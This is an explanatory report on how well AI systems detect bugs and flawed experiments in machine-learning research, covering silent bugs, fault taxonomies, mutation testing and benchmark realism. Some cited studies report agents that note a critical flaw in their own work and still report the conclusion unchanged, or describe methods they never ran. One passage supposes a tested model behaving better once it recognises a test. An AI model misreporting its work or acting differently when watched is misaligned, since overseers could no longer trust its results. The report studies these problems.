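# Measuring AI Ability to Diagnose Bugs and Flawed Experiments in Machine Learning Research

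## What is being measured, and why does automated research depend on it?

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of computing in which a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to examples, without a person writing down the rules. ML research relies on experiments, in which a researcher changes the data, the model or the training method, runs the program, and reports whether the result improved. Error detection in ML research is the task of judging whether the code has a bug, the training run failed, the comparison was unfair, or the conclusion goes further than the data.

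Researchers now measure how well AI systems do this checking. Most of the systems are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, or agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files and act over many steps. Many tests use planted errors, which the testers put into code or a paper so that they know the right answer. Others use natural errors, which researchers made by accident in real work. Both kinds of test concern honest mistakes, not deliberate sabotage by an AI system, which is a separate problem.

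### One small experiment

Suppose a team wants to improve the program that sorts a company's incoming emails into complaints and everything else. Staff have labelled 10,000 old emails by hand. The existing program uses only the body of each email, and the team thinks a separate component for the subject line would help. The existing program is the baseline, the method that the new one has to beat.

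The team first splits the data into a training set of 8,000 emails, a validation set of 1,000 and a test set of 1,000. During training, the program computes the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the staff's labels. It then changes the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this process thousands of times. A plot of the loss over time is called a loss curve. The team has to choose some settings itself, such as how large each change should be, so it trains several versions and keeps the one with the best accuracy on the validation set. It doesn't use the test set until the end, because a score that was used to choose the model overstates how well the model will do on new emails.

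Training also involves chance, because it starts from random numbers and takes the emails in random order. A number called the random seed fixes those choices. A different seed gives a slightly different model, so the team trains each method with five seeds and averages the results. The new method gets 91% of the test emails right and the baseline 89%. Finally, the team runs an ablation by removing the subject-line component and training again, and accuracy drops back to 89%. The team then claims in its report that a separate subject-line component improves complaint detection by two percentage points.

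Each step has its own way of going wrong.

| Step | An honest mistake | What it does to the results |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Staff disagreed about what counts as a complaint | Both scores are off, with no visible reason |
| Splitting | A reply that quotes an old complaint lands in the test set, and the original in the training set | Both scores come out too high |
| Training | A misspelt column name leaves every subject line blank | The new method scores about the same as the baseline |
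| Validation | The team picks its settings by test accuracy | The test score comes out slightly too high |
| Baseline | The team tries fifty settings for the new method and one for the old | A gain appears that the subject line did not cause |
| Ablation | Taking the component out also makes the model much smaller | Accuracy drops, for either of two reasons |
| Seeds | The team runs one seed per method | A gain appears that the next seed could wipe out |
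| Claim | The report promises better detection "for any business" | The numbers are right and the sentence is not |

None of these mistakes stops the program. The quoted reply is data leakage, which means the model is trained or selected using information that would not be available in real use. The blank subject line is a silent bug, which means the program finishes without an error message but gives wrong results. The shrunken model in the ablation is a confound, a second difference between the compared conditions that could explain the result. Even without these mistakes, the two-point gain amounts to only 20 emails out of 1,000, and a score near 90% on a test set of that size has a standard error of about one point due to the random selection of emails.

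Real experiments go wrong at the same places. In *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, Reiter reports that about 10% of MMLU, a question set widely used to compare language models, was wrong. He and his colleagues also tried to reproduce experiments from five papers and found bugs, errors in reporting or similar problems in all five. In one case, two systems had suspiciously identical scores because of a bug in the code that prepared their outputs for scoring. Five papers are a small sample, but nobody had picked them for being bad. *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) covers a similarly wide range of errors, using bugs that an AI agent planted in code for data loading, preprocessing, model architecture, training and evaluation. Agents that run experiments themselves also make errors of planning and effort. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) lists agents that leave out a critical control condition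 or run too few samples to see the pattern they are looking for.

### Noticing, locating, explaining, repairing

In the example of the blank subject lines, someone may notice that something is wrong because the new method's accuracy is suspiciously close to the baseline's. Locating the fault means finding the misspelt column name. Explaining its consequence means recognizing that the experiment never tested the subject line, so a conclusion of "no benefit" is unsupported, although the baseline's score is still valid. Repairing it means correcting the name, rerunning the new method and rewriting the report.

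Evidence suggests that noticing an error, locating it, explaining it and correcting it are separate skills. *MolErr2Fix* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) scored them separately on 1,193 errors that chemists had marked in AI-written descriptions of molecules. When the prompt held no worked examples, a different model led each task. Grok-3 was best at noticing which kinds of error were present, DeepSeek-chat at marking the faulty words, o4-mini at explaining and Gemini 2.0 Flash at correcting. Grok-3's explanations matched the experts' in 21.6% of cases, compared with 43.1% for o4-mini. Even Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the experts' corrections in only 12.5% of cases. The scores are weak evidence about ML today because the models are old and the subject is chemistry, but the change in ranking from task to task still suggests that the skills are separate.

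Models can succeed at either locating or repairing an error while failing at the other. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) calls locating errors the main limit, and cites work from 2024 in which models could repair an error once somebody had pointed to it but could not reliably find it. In *RepoDebug* (2025), a test on software bugs, models sometimes named the wrong line or the wrong type of error and still wrote a correct fix. Being good at the underlying task doesn't guarantee that a model can locate errors in it either. According to *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models of that year that were good at solving maths word problems were worse at finding the faulty step in a student's solution.

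The widest gap is between noticing a flaw and repairing it. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks from seven sciences to eight combinations of model and software. In 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), the agent wrote down a critical flaw in its own work during self-review and then reported the conclusion unchanged. An AI judge assigned these labels and agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues consider the group of labels that includes this one less certain than the rest. Even if many of these labels were wrong, a high score on noticing flaws would have been a poor guide to whether the final report was right.

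The ability to explain a flaw's consequences is the easiest to leave out of a test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents write papers on the research questions of two unpublished ML papers, whose authors then graded the results. AI reviewers had already raised many of the faults that the human experts found most damning, such as hand-picked test cases, but had listed them among numerous minor complaints. The agents gave all the complaints similar weight and added caveats where they should have changed the experiment.

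The form of a test therefore determines which ability it measures. An agent told to fix a broken program doesn't have to notice that something is wrong. *FLAWS* (2025) asks models to point to the passage of a paper that contains a planted error, which mainly tests the ability to locate errors. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) shows a sound experiment plan next to a flawed copy, so there is little to locate and the model has to judge the consequences of the changes. Performance also depends on the context in which a model sees an error. *InquiTree* (2026) inserted plausible but false results into agents' research runs, and also showed models the same results in isolation and asked directly whether they were valid. The models judged validity poorly in isolation and worse during a run, when they also had to plan the next step and keep track of a long record.

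### Counting a checker's mistakes

Three numbers describe how well a checker notices errors. Recall is the share of actual errors that it finds. Precision is the share of its reported errors that are real. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that it reports as flawed. A fourth number, the base rate, describes the work being checked and is the share of all items that are flawed.

Suppose a laboratory's agents produce 1,000 reports, of which 30% are flawed, and a checker catches 70% of the flawed reports but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

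| | Checker flags it | Checker accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed reports | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Sound reports | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

Of the 280 flags, 210 are right, so precision is 75%. The laboratory then uses the 720 accepted reports, of which 90, or 12.5%, are flawed, down from 30% of all reports.

Now let the agents improve until only 2% of reports are flawed, and keep the same checker. It catches 14 of the 20 flawed reports and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 sound ones. Only 14 of its 112 flags are right, which is again 12.5%, though this time the figure is the checker's precision. The accepted pile is now very clean (6 flawed reports in 888), but anyone who follows up the flags will find nothing wrong seven times out of eight, and may well stop following them up. With recall *r*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the general formula is

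precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

On a test in which half the items are flawed, the same checker would have a precision of 87.5%. Precision is hard to interpret without the base rate of flaws, and test makers usually choose a base rate far from the one in real work.

Recall on its own is even easier to misread, since a checker that flags everything has a recall of 100%. In the chemistry test by Wu and colleagues, one specialised model had a recall of 100% and a precision of 4.2%. The AI reviews in the study by Kirgis and colleagues raise a milder form of the same problem. The agents' self-review never recommended acceptance through fifteen rounds of revision, and the human experts agreed that both papers deserved rejection. But the experiment included no sound paper, so nobody can tell whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected anything.

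### Why automated research needs the ability

One reason to measure this ability is the volume of research that AI agents now help produce. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, though available computing power had also grown. People still judged which results to pursue. OpenAI also lists catching bugs among the research steps where a failure can hold up the entire loop. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026) refers to systems that produce papers of workshop standard, a lower bar than a main conference, for under $15 each, and describes automated verification as an open problem.

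Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of coding agents a field and no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, drafts and proofs that would take months to review. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. That is encouraging, but their fields were optimisation theory and physical science, where some results can be written as formal proofs that a computer checks line by line. No such check exists for the claim that a subject-line component helps. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

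In the worked example, if the agents produce 10,000 reports at the original 30% base rate, the same checker misses 900 flawed reports and raises 2,800 flags. At an hour per flag, reviewing them would take one person about a year and a half.

Errors also compound, because later experiments rely on earlier ones. If five accepted reports build on one another and each independently has a 12.5% chance of being flawed, the whole chain is sound only 51% of the time. The actual odds may be better, since a wrong result often comes to light when the next experiment fails to work, or worse if the flaw is in the measuring instrument. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that once agents invent their own metrics, a flaw in a metric passes into all the research that optimises against it. They also expect the volume of work to pressure human reviewers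 to hurry.

Their main concern is alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In ordinary ML research, a bug that ruins the model usually lowers its accuracy, which prompts somebody to look for the cause. Data leakage raises accuracy, so it prompts no such search. Alignment research often lacks even this limited protection. Researchers ultimately need to know whether a deployed model will act harmfully, but nobody can safely deploy a dangerous model to find out, so they study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty, and argue about what these imply. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. The model might then behave better than usual, and the report would record it as safe, with no drop in any score to signal the mistake.

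This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it does not apply equally to all alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith separates work that experiments or formal proof can check from conceptual work, which people can evaluate only by thinking it through. He puts much of alignment research in the checkable group. The ability to spot a bad experiment is most of what a reviewer needs for that group, but it would not be enough for conceptual work.

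### Is checking easier than producing?

If checking research takes much less work than producing it, the backlog is manageable, because machines can do the research and people, perhaps with help from other machines, can judge it. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, made this case in 2022 in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He pointed out that spectators who could never play professional football can see who is winning, and that buyers can compare phones they could not build. His example from research is that a paper at NeurIPS, one of the main ML conferences, takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12 hours in total. Yet when the conference sent the same papers to two separate committees, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject.

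That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would already agree on 62.5% of them. More importantly, agreement does not show that the decisions are correct. If neither committee runs the code, both will accept the paper with the blank subject lines, and this will count as a success for reviewing in the statistics. Leike also appeals to the widely held belief among computer scientists that some problems are far harder to solve than their solutions are to check. That belief concerns a class of problems called NP, whose solutions are quick to check by definition, so even if it is true, it does not show whether ML experiments are also quick to check.

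Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, sorts tasks by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to solve. A sudoku is slow to solve but easy to check. Checking somebody else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it from scratch, and such code makes up a good part of most ML experiments. Some claims take far longer to check than to make, such as a proposed diet that would need years of trials. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. With a good set of automatic tests, checking a program takes seconds. But somebody has to write the tests, and for a new experiment nobody knows the right answer in advance.

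The hardest cases for the optimistic view are experiments whose flaws leave no visible trace. *Agon* (2026) describes a robot-control experiment in which the robot never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts, yet the log recorded every attempt as completed normally. A person could see such failures at once in that project's robotics videos, but the agent treated the videos as ordinary evidence. Fei and colleagues found many failures that do not show in the written report, such as when the report describes a method that the agent's logs prove it never ran. In their 50-run sample, an AI judge that saw only the transcript of a run found 63.5% of the failures that human experts had marked. A judge that could open the code, logs and data files found 80.7%, but it also used a more detailed checklist, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference.

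Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate two meanings of "checking", confirming a suspected flaw and showing that an experiment has none. If a reviewer suspects that quoted replies have leaked into the test set of the email experiment, a text search will confirm it in minutes, far faster than rerunning the experiment. This is a strong argument for AI checkers, because a person only has to confirm what the checker reports. Showing that the experiment has no flaw means ruling out every possible leak, unfair setting and silent bug, which takes far longer than the few seconds it took to write the faulty line. Leike partly agrees, since he leaves open whether checking code is still easier than writing it when the checker isn't allowed to run it, and thinks that rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

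Reiter recommends spending an hour or two looking through a sample of the data, the model's outputs and the scores for anything strange, and says this catches many problems, though not all. When one of his students' simple models scored 100% on a difficult task, Reiter told him the cause was probably contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test answers. A smaller leak, such as one that raises accuracy from 89% to 91%, would not make the score look suspicious, so nobody would have a reason to check.

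## What goes wrong in machine learning code?

### Why a wrong program still runs

A tester can check a payroll program by working out each employee's correct pay by hand. Nobody can check a machine learning program this way, because people use machine learning where they can't specify the right behaviour themselves. *Practical Methodology*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, describes a neural network that gets 5% of its test items wrong on a new task. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether that is the best any network could do or whether a bug is adding several percentage points to the error rate.

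Training also compensates for some mistakes. A neural network computes its output in layers, and each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (weights) and adds others (biases). At every training step, the program computes a gradient *g* for each of these numbers, which is the rate at which the loss rises as the number rises, and moves the number in the opposite direction. For a bias *b* and a learning rate α, which sets the step size, the correct update is *b* ← *b* − α*g*. In the textbook's example, a programmer forgets the gradient and writes *b* ← *b* − α. Every bias then falls by α at every step, whatever the data. But the weights are still updated correctly, and on some data they can offset the falling biases well enough for the output to look normal.

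Karpathy gives more examples in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, a 2019 guide. Programmers often add mirror images of their training pictures to get more data, and if a label depends on left and right, they have to swap it too. A network trained without the swap can still do well, because it learns to recognise mirrored pictures and reverses its answers for them. Other mistakes raise the score. For example, an indexing error of one position can give a text model the word it is supposed to predict. Karpathy writes that a misconfigured network will usually train but "silently work a bit worse".

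### Ninety-two types of fault

In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) sorted faults in deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks) by cause. They read 477 discussions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and 271 bug reports and proposed fixes and 311 code changes from GitHub, where programmers share code. Only 149 of these 1,059 items concerned a fault specific to deep learning. Most of the others were ordinary programming errors or had nothing to do with fixing a fault.

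The team then interviewed ten researchers and ten practitioners for an average of 37 minutes each, which added 226 mentions of faults. This brought the total to 375 instances of 92 fault types, in five top-level categories.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The structure of the network | A team builds twice as many layers as the task needs |
| Tensors and inputs | The shape, type and format of tensors, the grids of numbers that a network processes | A developer passes in a grid with its rows and columns swapped |
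| Training | The data, its preparation, the loss and the settings | Nobody rescales the inputs to a common range |
| GPU usage | The graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic | The code refers to the wrong processor |
| API | Calls to the functions of a framework, the shared library on which the program runs | The programmer leaves out a necessary call |

The online material and the interviews turned up very different problems. Wrong tensor shapes came up 21 times online and 5 times in the interviews, while too little training data came up 14 times in the interviews and never online. A likely reason is that a shape error usually produces a message that a programmer can paste into a question, while a model that performs poorly produces no error message. Without the interviews, 27 of the 92 types would be missing.

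The team surveyed 21 other developers about 15 groups of faults. For 13 of the groups, at least half the developers had encountered such faults. Nearly all (95%) had encountered problems with training data, and 78% of those who rated these problems said they took a lot of effort to identify and fix. Nobody said this about wrong tensor shapes. The percentages are rough because there were so few respondents, but they suggest that the faults most common on forums are among the easiest to fix.

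The taxonomy doesn't record whether a fault crashes the program, and a single category can include faults that do and faults that don't. A wrong tensor shape normally stops the program at once, but one interviewee had loaded images with the colour channels in the wrong position and the program still ran.

### Silent bugs inside the framework

Humbatova and colleagues excluded bugs in the frameworks themselves. In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) studied such bugs in Keras, the most user-facing part of Google's TensorFlow framework. Silent bugs cause no crash, hang or error message. From 1,168 closed bug reports, the researchers kept the 77 that described a real, reproducible silent bug that was eventually fixed.

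About 30% of the 77 bugs were wrong calculations. One bug averaged the loss incorrectly whenever the last batch was smaller than the others. For a batch of two examples with a mean loss of 10 and a batch of one with a loss of 9, Keras reported an average of 9.5 instead of 9.67. Another 21% were wrong settings, such as a model that kept changing after a user set the learning rate to zero. In 13% of cases, saving and reloading a model changed it. One user's toy two-class model scored 100% before saving and 50%, the level of random guessing, after reloading.

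Some of the 77 silent bugs are harmless, such as a progress bar that flooded the screen with equals signs. But 13 of the 23 wrong calculations had the highest of the study's four levels of impact, which means they completely changed the model's results.

Of 103 developers whom Tambon and colleagues surveyed, 73% considered silent bugs more problematic than bugs that crash or hang. One wrote about wrong settings, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway". Even a user who notices a problem will probably suspect their own code first. So will a reviewer, human or AI, who reads every line of the experiment and finds nothing wrong because the bug is in the framework.

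### Which faults crash?

*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent collection that records symptoms as well as causes. It covers 705 failures that users of the open-source DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen model families had reported by April 2025. The users were either running the models or fine-tuning them (training them further on their own data). The program crashed in 61% of cases and ran but gave wrong output in 34%. In the rest, it hung or ran too slowly.

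| Cause | Crash | Wrong output | Hang or slowness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible software or systems | 149 | 67 | 13 |
| Wrong settings | 72 | 63 | 6 |
| Coordination between processors | 42 | 1 | 11 |
| Too little memory | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Misused functions | 32 | 7 | 1 |
| Low-precision numbers | 31 | 35 | 0 |
| Errors in the model's core code | 25 | 22 | 3 |
| Text processing | 10 | 41 | 0 |
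| Damaged files | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Unknown | 19 | 0 | 1 |

Faults crash a program when they break a rule that the computer enforces, such as a memory limit or the number of arguments a function accepts. Text-processing faults seldom break such a rule. Before a language model processes a text, a component called the tokenizer cuts it into pieces and adds special markers, for instance to show where a message ends. If the tokenizer puts a marker in the wrong place, the model still receives a valid sequence of pieces, so the program keeps running, but the model's answer may be garbled or never stop.

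Tokenizer defects usually produce wrong output, which Yu and colleagues call their distinctive signature, but most wrong output has other causes. Four in five text-processing faults led to wrong output, yet those faults account for just 17% of the wrong-output cases, behind incompatible software (28%) and wrong settings (26%).

Wrong output can also be easy to notice. In 94 of the 239 cases the model produced meaningless text, and in 46 it repeated itself. Only 13 cases involved fine-tuning that failed to converge or settled on a poor result, which is closer to a research experiment that fails without obvious signs. Wrong output may make up a growing share of failures as the software matures. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, it rose from 14% to 29% of reported failures, while crashes fell from 81% to 62%.

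### One softmax too many

One common silent bug is only one line long. Suppose a network sorts images into ten classes. For each image it produces ten raw scores, called logits. A function called softmax turns the logits *z*₁ to *z*₁₀ into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so the probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss is then −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The loss is zero when *p* is 1, and ln 10, or about 2.30, when the model gives all ten classes equal probability.

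In PyTorch, a widely used framework, the cross-entropy function performs both steps. The documentation of PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss* accordingly asks for unnormalized logits as input. A programmer who doesn't know this may write:

```python
logits = model(images)                   # ten raw scores per image
probs  = F.softmax(logits, dim=1)        # the mistake
loss   = F.cross_entropy(probs, labels)  # applies softmax again
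```

Deleting the second line and passing `logits` to the third fixes the bug. PyTorch raises no error for the original code, because ten probabilities have the same shape and type as ten logits.

The loss now treats the probabilities as if they were raw scores. Write *p* for the probability of the correct class and *q*₁ to *q*₉ for the other nine. The program computes

loss = −ln( *e*^*p* / (*e*^*p* + *e*^*q*₁ + … + *e*^*q*₉) ) = ln( 1 + *e*^(*q*₁ − *p*) + … + *e*^(*q*₉ − *p*) ).

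No probability is below 0 or above 1, so each difference *q* − *p* is at least −1, and each of the nine terms is at least 1/*e*. Therefore

loss ≥ ln(1 + 9/*e*) = ln((*e* + 9)/*e*) ≈ 1.46.

The loss reaches this floor only when the model gives the right class a probability of 1. By the same formula, the loss is ln(*e* + 9), or about 2.46, when the model gives a wrong class a probability of 1, so the loss can never move by more than 1. The next table is calculated on the assumption that the model divides the probability it doesn't give to the right class equally among the nine wrong classes.

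| Probability of the correct class | Correct loss | Loss with the extra softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.47 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.46 |

Accuracy may still look acceptable, because softmax keeps the scores in the same order. The top class doesn't change, so the code that counts correct answers still works.

The extra softmax weakens the signal the model learns from. At the start of training, when every probability is near 0.1, it shrinks the gradients on the logits to a tenth of their proper size. Adam, a popular training method that rescales its own steps, cancels much of this shrinkage. But when the model gives almost all the probability to a wrong class, the gradient from that image falls almost to zero when it should be close to its largest, and Adam can't restore it. According to *Why Your Final Layer Shouldn’t Have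 Softmax*, the model still learns, but more slowly and less stably, and it ends up with a worse result. If only the baseline's code in a research comparison contains the extra line, the new method gets credit for a gain that it didn't produce.

The extra softmax is easier to notice on some datasets than on others. In the forum thread *Cross Entropy loss is not decreasing*, a user's code worked on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but on two harder sets of images the loss stayed near 2.30, the value for pure guessing. Removing the softmax made the loss fall but did not improve the accuracy, so something else was probably wrong too. The person who spotted the mistake had often seen students make it. *Guide 3*, a debugging guide for students at the University of Amsterdam, lists a mismatch between the loss and the network's final step as the most common mistake. In *Multi-class cross entropy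 loss and softmax in pytorch*, someone admitted that the example code in their own PyTorch forum answer contained the extra softmax.

Karpathy's recommendations include two quick checks, and only the second catches this bug. The first is to confirm that the loss starts at the value for guessing, 2.30, which it does with or without the extra line. The second is to train on a handful of examples until the network has memorised them, when the loss should be almost zero. With the extra line, it would stop at 1.46.

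### What the collections leave out

People can only report bugs they notice. Suppose half of all faults are silent, and users report every crash but only one in ten silent faults. Silent faults would then make up 9% of the reports. The 77 silent bugs among 1,168 Keras reports are therefore weak evidence of how common silent bugs are.

People also don't post everything they notice. Several of Stack Overflow's top answerers told Humbatova and colleagues that the site's questions differ from the problems working developers face, and one called them "completely different worlds". Humbatova and colleagues also excluded general programming errors. That rule would probably have excluded the misspelt column name that blanked every subject line in the email experiment, although it ruins the experiment as thoroughly as any fault in the taxonomy. Their material dates from 2019 or earlier, so it records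 people's mistakes. AI agents may make a different mix of mistakes, which would limit how realistic a test built from such collections can be.

The largest gap concerns big training runs. Developers train large language models on hundreds or thousands of GPUs, using frameworks that divide the model and the data among them. In *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Zhan and colleagues (2025) sorted 849 user reports about three such frameworks and found that 45% of the symptoms do not occur in ordinary frameworks. In the stage where the processors connect to one another, the figure was 95%. The researchers excluded reports that were too vague to reproduce the bug and reports that drew no comments. These exclusions make the remaining labels more reliable, but they tend to leave out faults that appear only once, on a large cluster.

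In *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) examined 308 bugs that the developers of the same three frameworks had fixed. Some were silent, such as one that made the component supplying training data keep loading the same prompts. Symptoms were a poor guide to causes, since nearly every root cause could lead to a crash, wrong output, a failed installation or slow running. Almost half of the fixes changed ten lines or fewer, so the hard part is often finding the line. Developers normally rerun a program to find a bug, but few teams could repeat a run like the training of the language model BLOOM, which took 384 GPUs three and a half months. The companies that train the biggest models mostly keep failures during initial training private, and the 2026 collection of 705 failures excludes that stage.

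## How are realistic test bugs collected and planted?

A debugging test needs programs with bugs the tester already knows. Testers can collect historical bugs, which someone introduced by accident and later fixed, or break a working program with a mutation.

### Old bugs or new ones

Collecting old bugs takes far more labour than planting new ones. A tester has to find the faulty code, the fix and the training data, install software that may be years out of date, and confirm that the program still fails. One well-known collection, defect4ML, holds 100 bugs from GitHub and Stack Overflow. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) reports that defect4ML's makers could reproduce only 3.5% of the GitHub issues and 2.9% of the Stack Overflow posts about deep learning faults. At those rates, finding 100 usable bugs requires checking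 about 3,000 reports. For *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) planted 50,137 bugs in ordinary Python software for $1,360 and about 20 hours of human work, or about a second and a half of that work per bug.

An AI model may also have seen the answer to an old bug during its training. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined 305 historical faults and found that 84% came from Stack Overflow, where answers are posted below each question. A model could recall such an answer without diagnosing the bug. The same risk applies to any set built from public bug reports, including Denchmark, which Wu and colleagues list alongside defect4ML in *BuggyMLE*.

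A new mutation has no published answer, but the original program may be public, and a model that has memorized it can find the altered line by comparison. Yang and colleagues chose packages with at least 1,000 stars (user bookmarks) on GitHub, so the correct code was probably in many models' training data.

The main argument for using historical bugs rather than mutations is realism. Researchers have now examined whether historical bugs are in fact realistic and whether mutations are unrealistic.

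### Mutation testing

Software engineers developed mutations to measure how good a program's tests are. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Run the tests on the original program and keep the ones it passes.
2. Apply a mutation operator, which is a rule for making a small change, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. Each changed copy of the program is a mutant.
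3. Run the tests on every mutant. If a result differs from the original's, the tests have "killed" the mutant. Otherwise it survives.
4. Divide the number of killed mutants by the number of all mutants to get the mutation score.

Suppose a payroll program adds overtime to basic pay, and a mutant subtracts it. If every test uses an employee with no overtime, both versions give the same answer and the mutant survives. The programmer then knows to add a test for an employee with overtime.

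Mutation testing, which makes small changes to a program to see whether its tests catch them, depends on two assumptions from the 1970s. The first is that programmers usually write nearly correct code, so small changes resemble their mistakes. The second is that tests which catch simple faults also catch more complicated ones. The changed programs, called mutants, can also be used to test how well a person or an AI debugs, because the tester knows exactly which line changed.

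### Killing a mutant when training is random

Ma and colleagues adapted the procedure to deep learning. Eight of their operators changed the training data or the training program, for example by mislabeling some examples or removing a layer. Another eight changed the model after training, which avoided retraining it. A test input killed a mutant if the original model classified the input correctly and the mutant did not.

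This rule fails because training is random. If a team trains the worked example's email classifier twice with different seeds, the two copies will disagree on some of the 1,000 test emails. The second copy has no fault, yet the rule would count it as a killed mutant. Ma and colleagues noticed that a large test set kills mutants too easily, so their score counted how many classes of input each mutant got wrong. They still compared single trained models. They also wrote that their operators were not meant to simulate human mistakes.

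Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) dealt with both problems in *DeepCrime*. They derived 35 operators from three studies of real faults, 27 of them from the taxonomy of 92 fault types, and left out faults that always cause a crash. Their tool, also called DeepCrime, implements 24 of these operators for Keras programs.

| What DeepCrime changes | Operators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5 | Give some examples the wrong label |
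| Training settings | 4 | Lower the learning rate |
| Activation functions (the non-linear steps between layers) | 3 | Remove one |
| Regularisation (limits that discourage memorising) | 5 | Add a penalty on large weights |
| Weights and biases | 3 | Start the weights from different values |
| Loss function | 1 | Use a different one |
| Optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) | 2 | Use a different one |
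| Validation | 1 | Remove the validation set |

Most of the other 11 operators alter the network's layers, which can force changes in the rest of the network.

To decide whether a test set kills a mutant, DeepCrime trains the original and the mutant 20 times each and compares the two sets of scores. For the mutant to count as killed, the *p*-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the mutation had no effect) must be below 0.05, and Cohen's *d* (the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the runs) must be at least 0.5.

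Suppose the original email classifier averages 89.0% over its 20 runs, and all versions have a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

| Version | Average accuracy | Cohen's *d* | *p*-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant A: 2% of labels wrong | 88.8% | 0.4 | 0.21 | Survives |
| Mutant B: 10% of labels wrong | 88.4% | 1.2 | below 0.001 | Killed |

With only one run of each version, mutant B would beat the original about one time in five. Twenty runs are enough to show that mutant B is worse than the original, but not that mutant A is, though mutant A is also faulty and gets two fewer answers right per thousand emails. At 20 runs, a mutant has to differ from the original by about 0.6 standard deviations to reach significance, so this criterion keeps the more damaging faults and discards the subtle ones unless the tester does more runs.

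DeepCrime partly makes up for this by looking for mild versions of each fault. When an operator's strength is adjustable, such as the share of training data to delete, the tool tries the strongest setting first, then uses binary search to find the mildest setting that the tests still kill. In one example from the paper, the training data kills every deletion above 5%, while the test set kills only deletions above 25%. The test set's mutation score for this operator is therefore (0.99 − 0.25) / (0.99 − 0.05) = 0.79.

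All this retraining takes a lot of compute. Humbatova and colleagues did 13,400 training runs for five fairly small systems, with 20 runs for each of 670 settings. Removing the validation set did not change the scores enough to kill the mutant on any of the five. In a research project, the same change might lead a team to pick its settings by test accuracy, a serious mistake that comparing scores can miss.

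*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) later used mutants from *DeepCrime* to test language models. It started from 850 mutants, kept those that caused a statistically significant drop in accuracy, and filtered these further to get a set of artificial faults.

### How real are the "real" faults?

Jahangirova and colleagues first posted their audit of historical bug sets in 2024 and revised it in October 2026. They searched the literature for collections of reproducible deep learning faults and found five usable ones containing 490 faults. They excluded 185 of these, for example because a link was dead, the "bug" was only a how-to question, or the faulty and fixed versions were identical.

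Two of the researchers then independently compared each of the other 305 faults with the post or code change it came from. A fault counted as realistic if the faulty code, the fix and the training data all matched the source, and the data itself was realistic. Only 47 faults (15.4%) met all four conditions.

| Collection | Faults examined | Code and fix match the source | All four conditions met |
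|---|---|---|---|
| TFBugs2018 | 21 | 16 | 4 |
| DeepLocalize | 38 | 13 | 11 |
| DeepFD | 36 | 6 | 2 |
| defect4ML | 68 | 48 | 29 |
| SFData | 142 | 44 | 1 |
| Total | 305 | 127 | 47 |

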